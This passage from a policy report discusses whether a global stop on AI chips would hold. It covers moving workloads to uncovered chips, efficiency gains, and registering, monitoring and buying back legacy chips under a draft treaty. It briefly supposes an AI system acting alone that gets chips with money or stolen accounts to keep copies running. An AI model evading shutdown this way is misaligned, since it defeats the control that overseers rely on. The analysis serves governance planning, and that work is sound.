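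The warning could come from a leak, a public debate about the order, or a licensing scheme. If chips hold 30-day licences with staggered renewal dates, the operator would see the first refusals while most of its chips were still working. The saved state of a trillion-parameter training run is about 16 TB, which takes less than four hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. A shutdown command sent to every chip at once would give much less warning.

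Some of the movement would happen years before a stop. Barnett expects that governments might stockpile chips to use outside a ban if they saw one coming. Ansari describes how a developer could split a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the size they must report, much as money launderers split bank deposits. Gomes warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards offshore providers and illegal suppliers.

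Moving a large workload to uncovered chips would still be difficult. When demand is strong, most of these chips are already in use. A developer that suddenly needed 100,000 of them would have to rent, buy or steal them from many owners at once, and authorities could watch for that. An AI system acting alone would need money or stolen accounts to get them. For training, the chips would also have to be in a large cluster. If a hyperscaler ran that cluster, the company could switch the machines off even if the chips had no remote shutdown feature.

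These obstacles matter much less to someone who wants to keep a few copies running, because a search for 16 spare chips would attract little attention. The ability to move to other chips therefore weakens a partial stop most when few chips are needed.

### Efficiency gains

Chips that the stop doesn't reach become more useful as developers find ways to train models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both ends of that range to a model at Grok 4's level, starting from 5 × 10²⁶ operations and allowing 90 days for training.

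| Years of progress | H100e needed at 3 times a year | H100e needed at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 161,000 | 161,000 |
| 1 | 54,000 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 45 |
| 3 | 6,000 | Less than 1 |

Nobody knows whether the higher rate could last for three years, or at what level a model becomes dangerous. These uncertainties are far larger than those in any estimate of how many chips a stop would reach. Even the lower rate would more than offset the loss of old hardware. If a tenth of the legacy chips failed each year while efficiency tripled, the effective training capacity of the remaining chips would still grow 2.7-fold a year.

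Progress in algorithms also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could make the chips a shutdown didn't reach dangerous with little warning, even if they had seemed harmless before.

One reply is that the same discoveries also improve covered chips. If the danger depends on staying ahead of other people, for instance by finding software flaws before anyone can fix them, a fixed stock of old chips would fall behind as defenders bought better ones. But falling behind would not remove the danger if a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example, because defence could be too difficult however good the defenders' AI was.

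Their own answer is to restrict research that makes AI more capable, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Without such limits, they argue, the smallest cluster governments have to monitor would shrink to a third of its size every year until the rules covered home computers. They doubt that monitoring home computers would be feasible and think it would be wrong anyway. Restrictions on research would need far more political support than a rule about chips and might be harder to enforce.

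### Registering, concentrating and buying back old chips

Governments could also find legacy chips and supervise them. One proposal is MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of the estimated total for Grok 4, and require governments to register and monitor every group of chips larger than 16 H100e. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a monitored site, but would still own them and use them remotely.

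Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same job. A group of slower chips also needs registration if it has more than 1,280 GB of memory, which would be enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters by the standard method. Anyone who wanted to train a larger model on unregistered chips would have to split it between sites.

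The main text of the draft gives governments 120 days to register everything. An appendix sets out a slower schedule that starts with the largest clusters.

| Size of cluster (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

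The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. For clusters of 1,000 or fewer, the deadline falls close to when an illegal run that began on the first day would pass the limit. Governments would register most of the world's AI compute early, because it is in the larger clusters. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 H100e to be hard to find, and they concede that a slower schedule would give states more chances to hide chips.

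The 16-chip limit would do little to stop people from running a model that has already been trained. If 1% of the 20 million H100e stayed in unregistered groups of 16, those groups could run half a million copies of a trillion-parameter model under the assumptions above. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want the treaty in force before anyone trains a dangerous model, and they would let people keep using existing models. Barnett says that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to gather and monitor even the small groups of chips that could run it.

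Registration could partly make up for a missing remote-disable feature. An inspector who knows where a legacy chip is can check that it has no power. The draft lists remote deactivation as one possible method of control, along with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power-use measurements. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could add such mechanisms to old chips within one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

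The draft suggests that governments buy chips from owners who would rather give them up. Governments could also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody repaired them in secret, and offer benefits such as subsidised electricity to owners who moved their machines to a monitored site. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, a million H100e would cost about $31 billion, or roughly 3% of what companies were on course to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. Used chips should be cheaper, although such a large purchase would push up the price. If the US government forced owners to hand over their chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate them.

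A voluntary buyback would mostly attract people with no strong reason to keep their chips. Someone planning a forbidden training run would not sell, and neither would the owner of a smuggled GPU who feared prosecution. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They suggest looking for such chips through sting operations, rewards for whistleblowers and monitoring of repair shops.

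It would be easier to keep new chips from being scattered among small buyers in the first place. Barnett recommends putting limits on direct sales to these buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies. Countries without large data centres might object, and Gomes considers dependence on a few foreign cloud companies a danger in itself. Chipmakers could instead limit how many new chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted connections between accelerators that could enforce such a limit while still letting small groups of chips do ordinary work.

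A full treaty is a long way off, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. In the much more modest first stage of their plan, the United States and China would each track the AI chips on their own territory and make limited declarations of what they found.
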